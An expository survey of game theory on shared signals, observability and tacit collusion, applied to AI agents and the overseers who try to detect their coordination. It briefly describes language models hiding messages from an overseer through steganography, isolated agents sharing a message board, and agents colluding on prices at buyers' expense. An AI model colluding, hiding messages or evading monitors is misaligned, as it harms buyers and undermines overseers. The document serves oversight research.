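# Information structure in interactions between AI agents: shared signals, observability, coordination and oversight

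## What an information structure is, and what kinds of signal agents can share

An information structure specifies who observes what, when they observe it, and who knows that the others observe it. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It matters for AI because companies have begun to put AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions with little human supervision, into settings where other agents also act. In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement *New Report* described groups of such agents as still relatively rare, but noted that some already traded million-dollar assets or recommended actions to commanders in battle. What each agent can see of the others shapes what they do together, and outsiders can notice that behavior only if they can see enough of it.

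Suppose two AI agents, A and B, sell the same product while a regulator acts as overseer, meaning a person, body or system that watches the agents but is not a player in their game. Each unit costs a seller 4, and for simplicity a seller can charge only 10 or 8. Ten buyers each want one unit and go to the cheaper seller, splitting evenly if the prices match. If both charge 10, each sells five units at a profit of 6 and earns 30. If both charge 8, each earns 20. If A charges 8 while B charges 10, A gets all ten buyers and earns 40, and B earns nothing.

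If the game is played once, its only stable outcome is for both sellers to charge 8. Neither gains by changing its price alone, since a seller that went back up to 10 would lose all its buyers. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Both charging 10 is not an equilibrium, because either seller could take 40 instead of 30 by cutting its price. Sellers who meet every day are in a repeated game, where a strategy can make today's price depend on what happened yesterday. If a cut today means that both will charge 8 from tomorrow on, A gains an extra 10 once by cutting but loses 10 on every later day, so both may stay at 10. That price is supracompetitive, meaning higher than one-shot competition would produce. When sellers keep such a price at the buyers' expense without any agreement or message, economists call this tacit collusion.

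The whole argument depends on "what happened yesterday". B can respond to a cut only if it sees or can infer it, and each of four rules about who sees what gives a different game.

| Rule | What seller A observes | What the regulator observes |
|---|---|---|
| All prices public | Both prices, every day | Both prices, every day |
| Only a noisy market price public | Its own output and the market price | The market price |
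| Only one's own sales visible | Its own price and its own sales | Nothing, unless it demands the sellers' records |
| Private messages between the sellers | Whatever the other rules let it see, and B's messages | Whatever the other rules let it see, without the messages |

Under the first rule, each posted price is a public signal, meaning that every agent observes it and knows that the others do too. It is also common knowledge, meaning that A knows the price, knows that B knows it, knows that B knows that A knows it, and so on. Suppose instead that each seller secretly buys a feed of the other's prices. Each still sees the other's prices, but A no longer knows that B would notice a cut, so A has no reason to expect B to respond and good reason to take the 40. Seeing one another's actions is mutual observation (economists call it "monitoring", a word better kept for what overseers do),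 and it restrains a seller only when the seller knows about it.

The second rule fits a market where A and B choose how much to sell, and their total output and randomly varying demand determine a single price. A low price may mean that B sold a lot or that demand was weak. Under the third rule, A has only a private signal, meaning one that some agents (or just one) observe and others do not. A bad week for A might come from a secret price cut by B, but B cannot tell that A's week was bad. Real industries mix these cases. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out that when the economist George Stigler first raised the problem in 1964, he had in mind firms with private prices and public quantities, while most later theory assumed the reverse.

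In any such setting, we can ask when public signals, market prices or sight of one another's actions let agents coordinate, when an overseer can detect that coordination, and when one agent's private knowledge lets it exploit another. A rule that helps with one of these problems can worsen another. For example, publishing every price gives the regulator a complete record, but it also lets each seller see immediately when the other cuts its price, which can help them coordinate.

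### An outside event, a message, a price

An unsigned working paper, *Multi-Agent AI Risk Topology Framework* (2026), sorts the signals that agents share into three kinds and examines what an overseer could remove in each case. The classification is useful, but each kind has an older source in economics, and the older results do not always agree with the working paper.

A shared signal can be an arbitrary outside event. Suppose two sellers, A and B, each want to enter a new region that has room for only one, and both lose money if both enter. Both can see the last digit of yesterday's stock index, which has nothing to do with their product. A enters if the digit is even, and B enters if it is odd. Neither gains by ignoring the digit while the other follows it. Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium.

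Cass and Shell (1983), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, gave this idea its standard form. They call a variable intrinsic if it affects the fundamentals of an economy, meaning its endowments, preferences and production possibilities, and extrinsic if it does not. They call extrinsic variables "sunspots", a joking reference to W. S. Jevons's attempt to explain the business cycle by spots on the sun. Sunspots matter, by their definition, if they affect what some consumer ends up with. They show that sunspots have no effect if all consumers hold the same beliefs about them and can trade insurance against them beforehand. If some consumers arrive too late to insure, sunspots can have an effect even though everyone is rational.

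According to the working paper, such a signal only selects among equilibria that already existed, any random variable will do, and the pattern would return at once if someone wiped the agents' memories and switched the signal back on. Research in economics supports a weaker claim. Shell (2007) writes in the dictionary article *Sunspot Equilibrium* that sunspot equilibria can be lotteries over the equilibria of the economy without sunspots but typically are not, so an arbitrary signal can make new outcomes possible. Duffy and Fisher (2005), reporting what the study calls the first direct evidence of sunspot equilibria, from laboratory markets, found that these equilibria require a common understanding of what the signal means. Our two sellers must both already read "even" as "A enters". Two copies of one AI model might share that reading from their training. If two models from different developers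 instead learned it from experience, a memory wipe would destroy it.

An overseer can stop publishing the digit or scramble it, which the working paper describes as trivial. That seems right for one digit, but less clear if sellers could switch to another index or the calendar. Duffy and Fisher's study hints that changing the market format could also help. The sunspot mattered in a call market, which collects orders and clears them together, but did not necessarily matter in a double auction, where traders could watch bids and offers as they came in. However, moving sellers to a double auction would also give them a better view of each other.

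The second kind of signal is a message, such as A writing to B, "I am entering the new region." Economists call this cheap talk because it costs nothing to send and binds nobody. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) studied almost the same case, in which firms might enter a market with room for one, and showed that talk achieves partial coordination. Talk cannot achieve complete coordination if the firms' interests conflict even slightly. In our example, both sellers would like to be the entrant, so both may send the same message.

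Messages can also carry private knowledge. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that talk can be informative even though it does not affect payoffs directly, because listeners respond to it and a speaker who shares their interests loses by misleading them. Suppose A has better data than B on next month's demand. A plain statement is enough if A wants B to know the truth, but B should learn nothing from hearing that demand is strong if A wants B to believe so whatever the truth is.

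When two agents' interests only partly align, they can still share some information. Suppose demand t is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and B sets its price by its best guess of t. A does better when B's price is slightly higher, so A wants B to guess t + b, and does worse the further B's guess is from that target. A can't credibly report t exactly, because B knows A would inflate the number. But A can say "weak" when t is below some cutoff x and "strong" when it is above. B then guesses the middle of the range, which is x/2 for "weak" and (1 + x)/2 for "strong". The cutoff holds if A does equally well with either word when demand is exactly x. This requires x + b to lie halfway between the two guesses, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

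With b at 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and B guesses 0.15 after "weak" and 0.65 after "strong". If demand is 0.2, A would like B to guess 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, A truthfully says "weak". Once b reaches 0.25, the cutoff falls to zero and A's message tells B nothing about demand. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proves more generally that, under standard assumptions, the better-informed party always divides the possible values into ranges and in effect reports only the range. With some further assumptions, the listener does better as the two parties' interests come closer.

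There is always another equilibrium, in which B ignores whatever A sends and A may as well send meaningless messages. Farrell and Rabin call this equilibrium absurd when the players share a language and have no reason to lie. Their point matters for the many current agents that run on language models, which generate text. In the working paper's account, a message starts out arbitrary, gains meaning through repeated interaction, and loses it if the agents lose their memories. That may well describe a private code, but it doesn't describe two agents that write English, which understand each other on first contact and would do so again after any memory wipe. An overseer can close, limit or read the channel, though according to the working paper, agents may find a way around these controls.

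The third kind of signal is a price, which is the hardest for an overseer to deal with because it both affects payoffs and conveys information. When A cuts its price to 8, it earns 40 that day, and if prices are public, B also learns of the cut. Farrell and Rabin recall that Friedrich Hayek, in 1945, saw the sharing of information as the main efficiency of competitive markets. Sellers who would rather not compete can also use the information that prices carry. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel that polices itself while demand is uncertain. Each firm's output is hidden, but every firm sees the market price, and a low price can trigger a period of competition.

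Since there is no separate channel to shut, the working paper concludes that an overseer would have to alter the environment by changing the rules of the market, who learns what, or the timing of payoffs. For A and B, the overseer might publish prices weekly instead of immediately, or show them to buyers but not to the rival. Weekly publication would make it harder for buyers to compare current prices, and a rival could pose as a buyer to see prices hidden from it.

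Prices can also move together when neither seller is responding to the other. If A and B run on the same base model (a large general-purpose model from which developers derive many products), they may both settle on 10 because they reason alike. A coupling signal is any shared input, such as a common base model or a market price, that makes agents' choices move together. For a regulator who has only the price record, a large part of the problem is distinguishing this effect from collusion.

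### Coordination that people want, and coordination they do not

Coordination can be desirable, as when drivers keep to the same side of the road, or undesirable, as when firms fix prices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) bases its classification on this difference. Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same objective to align their behaviour. Conflict is any outcome, among agents whose objectives only partly overlap, in which one agent could do better without another doing worse. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as price fixing in markets.

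When both sellers charge 8, each earns 20, though each could have earned 30. Judged by the sellers' payoffs alone, this is a conflict with the same structure as two countries failing to disarm. It is healthy competition only if we also count the interests of the buyers, who are not players. *Institutional AI*, a January 2026 paper on collusion between language models, cites a taxonomy by Idowu and colleagues that lists this boundary, between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation, among the open problems. The paper calls that taxonomy the closest to its own concern.

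Hammond and colleagues identify seven risk factors behind the three failures. The first they discuss is information asymmetry, in which one party knows something relevant to a joint action that another does not. They illustrate its link to miscoordination with their own experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Unspecialised copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. The experiment shows that agents with a shared goal can still fail to coordinate if they follow different conventions. It doesn't measure how often this would happen on a road, because the model is old and the researchers built in the clash.

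Missing information can lead to conflict when agents bargain. A party that does not know how much the other would accept has to weigh the chance of a better deal against the risk of refusal. Sometimes both ask for too much and lose a deal that would have suited them both. Hammond and colleagues add that this problem comes from the parties' incentives, so more capable AI may not solve it.

Information asymmetry is less directly linked to collusion. Hammond and colleagues say that the seven factors can underpin all three failures, but their one-line summary of information asymmetry lists miscoordination, deception and conflict, and they do not mark it as a factor in either of their two case studies of collusion. One of those studies, on steganography (hiding a message inside innocent-looking text), suggests why. Language models got more past an overseer when they shared background knowledge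 that the overseer lacked. Colluding agents benefit from an asymmetry between themselves and their overseer rather than from one among themselves.

Overseers are still building basic tools for this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* of September 2026 recommends standard identifiers for agents, tests of how agents behave when they interact with other systems, continuous monitoring, and channels for reporting incidents.

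The evidence on the three questions comes from six kinds of source. Game theorists can prove what is possible under stated assumptions, but deployed agents may not meet them. Simulations let researchers control what each learning algorithm observes and see how its behavior changes, but the simulated markets are much simpler than real ones. Experiments with language models are closer to the agents that companies use, but the results may depend on the wording of the instructions and on models that developers soon replace. Tests of audits and monitors measure what an overseer catches when the experimenter already knows the answer. Studies of real markets involve real buyers and real money, but researchers usually can't see the algorithms. There is also one documented incident, from July 2026, in which supposedly isolated agents shared a message board. It shows that this can happen, but not how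 often it will.

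## Theory of one-off encounters: how shared signals let agents coordinate

When agents meet only once, none of them can reward or punish another later, so any coordination must depend on what they know when they act. Suppose our two sellers, A and B, are opening in a new region, and each can launch on a small or large scale. The table lists A's profit first, then B's.

| | B launches small | B launches large |
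|---|---|---|
| A launches small | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A launches large | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game Chicken. Each seller wants to be the large one, but only if the other stays small. One Nash equilibrium has A large and B small, and another has the reverse. In a third equilibrium, each seller launches large with probability 1/3. A small launch then earns 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4.67 on average and a large one earns 7 × 2/3 = 4.67, so neither seller can gain by changing its probability. The drawback is that both launch large one time in nine.

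A public coin toss prevents that collision. If heads means that A launches large and tails means that B does, neither gains by ignoring the coin, and each earns 4.5 on average. This is slightly less than 4.67, because the sellers now never both launch small.

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses the same payoffs to show that private advice can do better. An adviser picks one of three outcomes with equal probability (both small, only A large, only B large) and tells each seller only its own part. If A hears "small", B is equally likely to have heard "small" or "large", so obeying earns A (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, while launching large earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. If A hears "large", it knows that B heard "small", so obeying earns 7 and disobeying earns 6. The same holds for B, so both follow the advice and each averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5.

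The advice works because a seller that hears "small" does not know whether the other heard "small" or "large". If the adviser announced "both small" in public, each seller would launch large to earn 7 instead of 6. When the advice is private, a seller that hears "small" launches small because the other may be launching large. The adviser can recommend "both small" up to half the time, which gives each seller 5.25 on average. Above that share, a seller that hears "small" would launch large because the other is likely enough to have heard "small" too.

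Aumann's main claim is that agents can reach a correlated equilibrium without an appointed adviser. Suppose it is common knowledge that each agent chooses whatever maximizes its expected payoff given what it knows. Suppose also that the agents have a common prior, meaning that any difference in their beliefs comes from a difference in their information. Aumann proves that their choices will then follow the pattern of some correlated equilibrium. Correlated private information from any source can replace the adviser's signals. For AI agents, that might include overlapping training data or similar news feeds, in which case an overseer looking for messages between the agents would find none.

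Without a common prior, the theory rules out very little. Aumann gives an example of a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Optimal play earns one of them 1, but if they start from different priors, both can expect to win 3. Two AI models from different developers may not have a common prior.

Shared signals do not help in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. For example, if A and B set prices only once, charging 8 earns more than charging 10 whatever the rival does, so a seller would ignore any advice to charge 10. Aumann notes that a shared coin cannot sustain cooperation in such games. Players can sustain it if they play repeatedly or can see each other's programs.

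### Sunspots and bank runs

The coin toss in Chicken is a sunspot in Cass and Shell's sense. It has no effect on costs or customers, but it determines who launches large. Shell's higher-stakes example is the bank run. A depositor with no urgent need for cash does best to leave it in the bank if others do, and to withdraw it if others are rushing to withdraw. Once people have made their deposits, calm and panic are both equilibria. Nobody would deposit if a run were certain, but people may deposit if a run follows only some rare public event. That event can then set off a run even though it reveals nothing about the bank. Shell reports that if such runs are unlikely enough, the best contract a bank can offer leaves them possible.

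Cass and Shell also construct an economy that has exactly one equilibrium when people ignore sunspots and at least one more when they take them into account. The event does not have to be public. *Correlated Equilibria and Sunspots* (Maskin and Tirole, 1987) studies a simple economy in which outside randomness changes the outcome only if agents observe it differently, much as the advice in Chicken had to be private. An overseer who watched only for public events could miss such signals.

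An overseer may be able to change the rules instead of the signal. Shell cites a model by Michael Woodford in which the economy has a single equilibrium if the government fixes the interest rate, but can be affected by sunspots if the government fixes the growth of the money supply. Another policy in Shell's survey, which holds prices to a target path, also prevents sunspots from having an effect but causes substantial inefficiency.

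### Why common knowledge matters

A public coin toss lets agents coordinate because its result is common knowledge. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that agents with many levels of "I know that you know" can still behave very differently from agents with common knowledge.

Suppose two sellers, A and B, can each switch to a new payment system or stay with the old one. Staying earns 0. If the new system works, switching together earns each seller 2, while switching alone costs 3. If it doesn't work, switching costs 3 whatever the other seller does. The probability that it works is 0.49, and only A finds out whether it does. If the system works, A's computer automatically emails B's, B's computer confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost, which happens to one message in a hundred. The exchange lasts a hundred messages on average,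 and each seller can see how many its own computer sent.

Neither seller ever switches, however many messages arrive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* starts with the agents that have sent nothing. If A's computer sent nothing, the system doesn't work, so A stays. If B received nothing, it is about 99% likely that the system doesn't work, so B stays too.

If A's computer sent one message and got no reply, either the message or B's confirmation was lost. The first is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can be lost only if the message arrived. A therefore assigns probability 0.5025 to B having received nothing, in which case B will stay. Even if B would switch in the other case, switching earns A at most 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 3, or about −0.51, so A stays. If B sent one confirmation and heard nothing back, it faces the same odds about A, so B stays too,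 and the argument repeats for every number of messages.

This prediction is hard to believe because the argument needs each seller to be certain that the other will reason through every step in the same way, which is a lot to expect of a person or a language model. The confirmations also contribute to the failure to coordinate. *Coordination in an Email Game without "Almost Common Knowledge"* (2003) introduces a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. In our example, suppose a mediator sends each seller a single message with the same 1% chance of being lost. A seller that receives its message expects to earn 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 3 = 1.95 by switching if the other also switches on receiving its message. However, *Faulty Communication* finds that coordination still fails with more realistic message timing and with more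 players, so the failure is not specific to the original setup.

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that private uncertainty can also select an equilibrium in what they called global games. Suppose two sellers each choose whether to switch to a new system of quality t. Staying earns a seller 0, while switching earns t if the other seller also switches and t − 1 if not. If t is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both sellers to switch, and also for both to stay.

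If each seller instead sees t with a small private error, only one equilibrium remains, in which each seller switches if its estimate is above 1/2. A seller whose estimate is below 0 stays whatever the other does. A seller whose estimate is just above 0 thinks the other's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so the other stays with a probability of at least about 1/2. Switching then earns at most about t − 1/2, which is negative, so this seller stays too. The same reasoning applies to successively higher estimates, up to 1/2. A matching argument starts from sellers with estimates above 1, who always switch, and works down to 1/2. When t is between 0 and 1/2, both sellers therefore stay, although both would gain by switching together.

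This uniqueness depends on private information being accurate enough relative to public information, as Morris and Shin (2002) explain in *Social Value of Public Information*. An overseer who publishes a very accurate estimate of t may therefore bring back the second equilibrium, and a sunspot could then determine which of the two the agents play. More communication doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that language-model agents also need a rule for selecting one convention among several.

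### Relying too much on the public signal

Morris and Shin's own model has a single equilibrium, so they can isolate a different effect. Many agents each try to choose a number close to both an unknown quantity, such as next month's demand, and the numbers others choose. The parameter r, between 0 and 1, is the weight each agent gives to matching the others. Everyone sees the same public estimate of demand, and each agent also has a private one. The public estimate has precision a and each private estimate has precision b, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error.

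An agent that cared only about forecasting demand would put weight a/(a + b) on the public estimate. In equilibrium, the agents instead give it the weight

a / (a + b(1 − r)).

With a = b = 1 and r = 0.75, that is 1/1.25 = 0.8, while a pure forecaster would use 0.5.

To derive the formula, suppose all the other agents put weight k on their private estimates and the rest on the public one. An agent can't see those private estimates, so its best guess of them is its own forecast of demand, which puts weight b/(a + b) on its private estimate. To balance both aims, it should therefore put weight (1 − r + rk) × b/(a + b) on its private estimate. In equilibrium this weight equals k, so k = b(1 − r)/(a + b(1 − r)), and the public estimate gets the rest.

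The public estimate matters more when an agent tries to predict what others think. If the public and private estimates are equally precise, the agent's private estimate has a weight of 1/2 in its forecast of demand, 1/4 in its forecast of the average forecast, and 1/8 at the next level. Even rational agents give extra weight to the estimate everyone can see, so an error in it moves them all in the same direction.

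Morris and Shin measure the social loss by the average squared distance between the agents' choices and the truth, which is (a + b(1 − r)²)/(a + b(1 − r))². The table shows this distance for b = 1 and r = 0.75.

| Precision of the public estimate | Weight agents give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no public estimate) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

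A poor public estimate can thus be worse than none. Morris and Shin report that Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because of a similar worry that noise in the monthly numbers made markets too volatile.

But the table also shows how bad the public estimate has to be for a small improvement in it to do harm. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, points out that in the same model this happens only if a is below (2r − 1)(1 − r)b. That threshold is positive only if the agents care more about matching one another than about being right, and it peaks at b/8, when r = 0.75. Svensson considers it extremely unlikely that a central bank would know so much less than a single private agent. When the two estimates are equally precise, the agents do better with the public one than without it, as in the last row of the table.

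Morris, Shin and Tong, in a reply with the same title, call both observations valuable and accept that the size of the effect is open to debate, but argue that if errors in the signals are correlated, harm is possible even when the public estimate is more precise than the private ones. Svensson replies that a sensible benchmark case of their example still favors disclosure. Correlated errors seem likely among AI agents that run on the same base model. Whether public information is good enough also depends on its source. A central bank's forecast may well be more accurate than any single trader's, but a rumor on a message board that agents share may not be more accurate than an agent's private information.

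If an overseer cares more about the group's average choice than about each agent's accuracy, overreacting to the public estimate does more harm, because averaging tends to cancel the agents' private errors but not the public error they share. With 100 agents and a = b = 1, the average choice would have an expected squared error of about 0.01 if the agents used the weights that minimize it. With the equilibrium weight of 0.8 on the public estimate, the error is about 0.64.

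The direction of the effect depends on what the agents want. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) finds, in a broader class of models, that wanting to match others makes agents' actions more sensitive to public information and raises aggregate volatility. Morris and Shin show that agents who want to differ from one another, such as firms that profit by producing more when rivals produce less, instead rely too much on their private information. Morris and Shin's welfare result assumes that one agent's gain from matching is another's loss. If society benefits when agents coordinate, the case against public information is weaker.

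A public signal can even come from an opponent. The preprint *How a group that cannot communicate knows itself by its enemy* (Falco, 2026) studies teams whose members cannot talk to each other but can all see how an adversary reacts to them. Suppose each member knows the result of one coin toss and the team needs to know whether the total number of heads is odd. If the adversary's reaction reveals the answer, the team learns something that would otherwise require a message from every member. The adversary would like to mislead the team, but doing so interferes with its own task. In Falco's model, the team can sometimes get a truthful reaction by committing in advance to rely on the reaction less than it otherwise would, which makes lying less worthwhile. This works only if the adversary knows the team's rule and believes the team will follow it.

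### Seeing how the other agent decides

The strongest form of observation is seeing the other agent's decision procedure, which can make cooperation stable even in the one-off price game, where public and private signals fail. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz considers players who each submit a program that can read the other's program before it acts. Suppose both sellers submit the same program: "If the rival's program is identical to this one, charge 10. Otherwise, charge 8." Each then earns 30. A seller that submits anything else faces a rival charging 8 and can earn at most 20. Neither gains by changing its program, so the sellers sustain the high price without meeting again or exchanging any message beyond the programs.

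Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. For our sellers, payoffs of 20 each also meet this condition, so the theory shows that collusion is possible but doesn't predict it. The sellers still have to settle on compatible programs, which is itself a coordination problem.

Requiring an exact match is also fragile, since renaming one variable would stop two otherwise identical programs from cooperating. In 2014, Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues proposed a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. They used a theorem of mathematical logic to show that two such programs can each find the required proof, even if their code differs.

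Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) uses simulation instead. With a small probability, say 5%, the program charges 10 without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates the rival's program playing against it and charges whatever price the rival chooses. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 20 steps on average and both programs always charge 10. If a rival always charges 8, the program charges 10 only 5% of the time, so the rival earns 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 20 = 21 instead of 30.

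The main practical objection is that a seller could show a cooperative program and then override it when setting its price, unless some trusted system runs the code. Simulation can also take a lot of computation. Even an agent with full access to a modern neural network's weights may be unable to predict what the network will do.

*Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), by Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, relaxes the requirement of full access by letting agents see only a single number that measures how similar they are. The paper proves that this can support the same cooperative outcomes as full transparency, and finds in experiments that simple machine-learning methods can learn to cooperate this way.

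Suppose a test reports to both sellers whether they are "alike", and each charges 10 after that report and 8 otherwise. If the test reports "alike" for two such programs 90% of the time, each earns 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Suppose the test also wrongly reports "alike" 20% of the time when one seller always charges 8. That seller earns 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 24, less than the 29 it would earn by cooperating.

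An older argument for cooperation doesn't need the test. An agent that knows it faces an exact copy might reason that both will choose the same price, earning 30 each at a price of 10 or 20 each at a price of 8, and so choose 10. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. Critics object that the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, and that 8 still earns more whichever price the copy chooses. Oesterheld and Treutlein's setting avoids this dispute because the similarity score depends on the program each seller submits. Cooperation there is an ordinary Nash equilibrium between the people who choose the programs.

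The test has to measure similarity in the part of the program that sets the price. Two agents could share a base model and nearly all of their code while one has an extra instruction to undercut the other. If such a pair is classified as "alike" half the time, the undercutting seller earns 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 30 on average, more than the 29 it would earn by cooperating, and the arrangement fails. Experiments are needed to determine how similarly copies of one language model behave.

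## Theory of repeated encounters: what agents must observe to sustain collusion

Sellers who meet every day can keep prices high without reading each other's programs, because each can respond tomorrow to what the other did today. But it is hard for each to find out what the other did. Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cutting is the greatest obstacle to collusion where no new firms can enter. Rivals who lose customers to a secret discount may blame weak demand.

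Sellers A and B have the same costs and buyers as before, but can now charge any price up to 10, the most a buyer will pay. If both charge 10, each still earns 30, but if A charges a cent less than B, A earns almost 60. In a single encounter, the sellers would undercut each other until the price fell to their cost of 4 and neither earned anything.

Now suppose they meet every day, each sees the other's price, and both charge 4 forever after any cut. The discount factor, δ, is what a profit of 1 tomorrow is worth today, given interest and the chance that the market will not exist tomorrow. Staying at 10 is worth 30/(1 − δ) to each seller, while cutting earns 60 once and nothing afterwards, so the price of 10 holds if δ is at least 1/2.

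Collusion is harder to sustain when cheating is observed with a delay. The lecture slides *Analysis of supergames* work out the case in which a cheater has two periods before its rival responds. By the same reasoning, if A can cheat for k days, collusion survives only if δ^k is at least 1/2. With δ at 0.9, it survives a delay of six days but not seven, so an overseer who made sellers publish prices weekly instead of daily could break it, provided B had no other way to notice a cut. However, a discount of 10% a day is very steep. With δ at 0.999, A would have to cheat unnoticed for almost two years before cheating became more profitable than colluding, so delay alone does little to stop patient sellers from colluding.

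In this market B would notice a price cut by A at once anyway, because it would leave B with no customers. Stigler's problem arises only if B could lose its customers for some other reason.

### Price wars that nobody caused

Green and Porter showed that some collusion can survive this problem, even when firms see only the market price and not one another's output. The firms in their model agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to competitive output for a fixed time and then resume colluding. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes it more likely that the price will fall below the trigger. In equilibrium these two effects balance, so no firm overproduces. But weak demand can also push the price below the trigger, so firms sometimes return to competitive output even though nobody cheated.

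Every firm in the model knows that the others have not overproduced. They still punish low prices because, if they ignored them, overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would start doing it. Once a punishment phase has begun, no firm gains by cutting its output alone, since competitive output is its best response to the others' output.

Jean Tirole's textbook has a simpler version with two sellers, and Nilssen's *Dynamic oligopoly theory* derives it step by step. Each day, there is a probability α that no buyers turn up. Each seller sees only its own sales, so a seller that sells nothing cannot tell whether there were no buyers or its rival undercut it. Both charge 10 until at least one of them sells nothing. They then charge 4 for a punishment phase of T days and return to 10. The start of this phase is common knowledge because if there were no buyers, both sellers sold nothing,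 and if one seller took all the buyers, it knows that the other sold nothing.

Let V be the value to a seller of being in the collusive phase. With probability 1 − α, buyers turn up, the seller earns 30, and collusion continues. Otherwise, T days without profit follow, and a punishment phase that starts tomorrow is worth δ^T × V tomorrow. This gives

V = (1 − α)(30 + δV) + α × δ^(T+1) × V,

or, solving for V,

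V = 30(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − α)δ − αδ^(T+1)).

If A undercuts B on a day with buyers, it gains an extra 30 but sets off a punishment phase that would not otherwise have happened. On a day without buyers, the cut makes no difference. A therefore has no reason to cheat if the punishment costs it at least 30:

δ(1 − δ^T)V ≥ 30.

Substituting for V and rearranging gives the condition for collusion:

2(1 − α)δ + (2α − 1)δ^(T+1) ≥ 1.

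Suppose δ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. With a one-day punishment, the left side is 0.972, which is too low, and the punishment would cost a cheater only about 22. With two days, the left side is 1.037 and the cost is about 39, so two days are enough. V is then about 231. If the sellers could see each other's prices, they would never need to punish an innocent rival, and V would be 270. They lose about 15% because they can't tell bad luck from cheating.

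The cost rises quickly as days without buyers become more common. The table keeps δ at 0.9 and uses the shortest punishment that works.

| Chance of a day without buyers (α) | Days of punishment needed (T) | Value of colluding (V) | Loss compared with full observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 231 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 179 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 109 | 48% |
| 0.4 | 8 | 59 | 67% |

The sellers want the shortest punishment that deters cheating, because every bad day triggers it, even when no one has cheated. Above an α of about 0.44, no punishment is long enough, since even a permanent one deters cheating only if 2(1 − α)δ is at least 1. Very patient sellers can tolerate more noise, but even they cannot sustain collusion once α reaches 1/2, because it then breaks down so often without any cheating that a seller has little to lose by cheating.

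The main lesson for an overseer is that a price war can be a sign of a working cartel, since in Green and Porter's model occasional price wars keep the cartel together. Green and Porter note that economists had usually taken a sharp fall and later recovery in prices as a sign that a cartel was fragile, and that some had argued regulators need not intervene in such a market. Their example is an industry in which a trade association sends out weekly prices and a ten-week price war breaks out about once a year. Those figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

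The model does not explain how firms would settle on a trigger price and a length of punishment. Green and Porter thought that such a complex agreement would most naturally be explicit, though they allowed that it could arise tacitly. The question matters more now that pricing algorithms in simulated markets can learn to punish price cuts without being told to collude.

### How a better public signal helps colluders

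If noise hinders collusion, less noise should help it. Kandori (1992) proved, more generally, in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that the set of payoffs players can sustain in a repeated game expands when a public signal becomes more precise. He calls one signal more precise than another if adding noise to the first could produce the second.

Suppose both sellers read a newspaper that reports half of all days without buyers and makes no false reports. A and B can agree not to punish each other after such a report. With α at 0.1 and two days of punishment, this raises V from 231 to about 249, which halves the loss from imperfect observation. The agreement doesn't protect a seller that cheats, because there are buyers on the day it cheats and the newspaper won't report otherwise.

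The sellers also can't be worse off with the newspaper, because they could agree to ignore it. More generally, they could use a public coin toss to make a precise signal as vague as the old one and then behave as they did before, so they can still sustain anything they could with the vaguer signal.

An overseer who publishes accurate market statistics may therefore help sellers collude, even if the statistics contain nothing about individual firms. But this reasoning covers only players who condition their behavior on public information alone. Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, found that players can sometimes make better use of the same signals if they also consider their own past actions, which the other players do not see. The public signal then no longer determines what players can achieve.

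### When colluders are better off knowing less

Some real cartels have deliberately limited what their members learn about one another. Firms in the European cartel for isostatic graphite, a material used in electrodes and semiconductors, passed a calculator around the table at their Italian meetings. Each firm secretly added its own sales, so that everyone saw only the total. These firms were already breaking the law, so a wish to comply with it does not easily explain why they hid their individual sales.

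*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) argues that better information helps a cartel catch cheats and adjust the agreed price to current demand, but also helps each member work out when and where cheating would be most profitable. If this last effect is strong enough, the cartel does better when its members know less.

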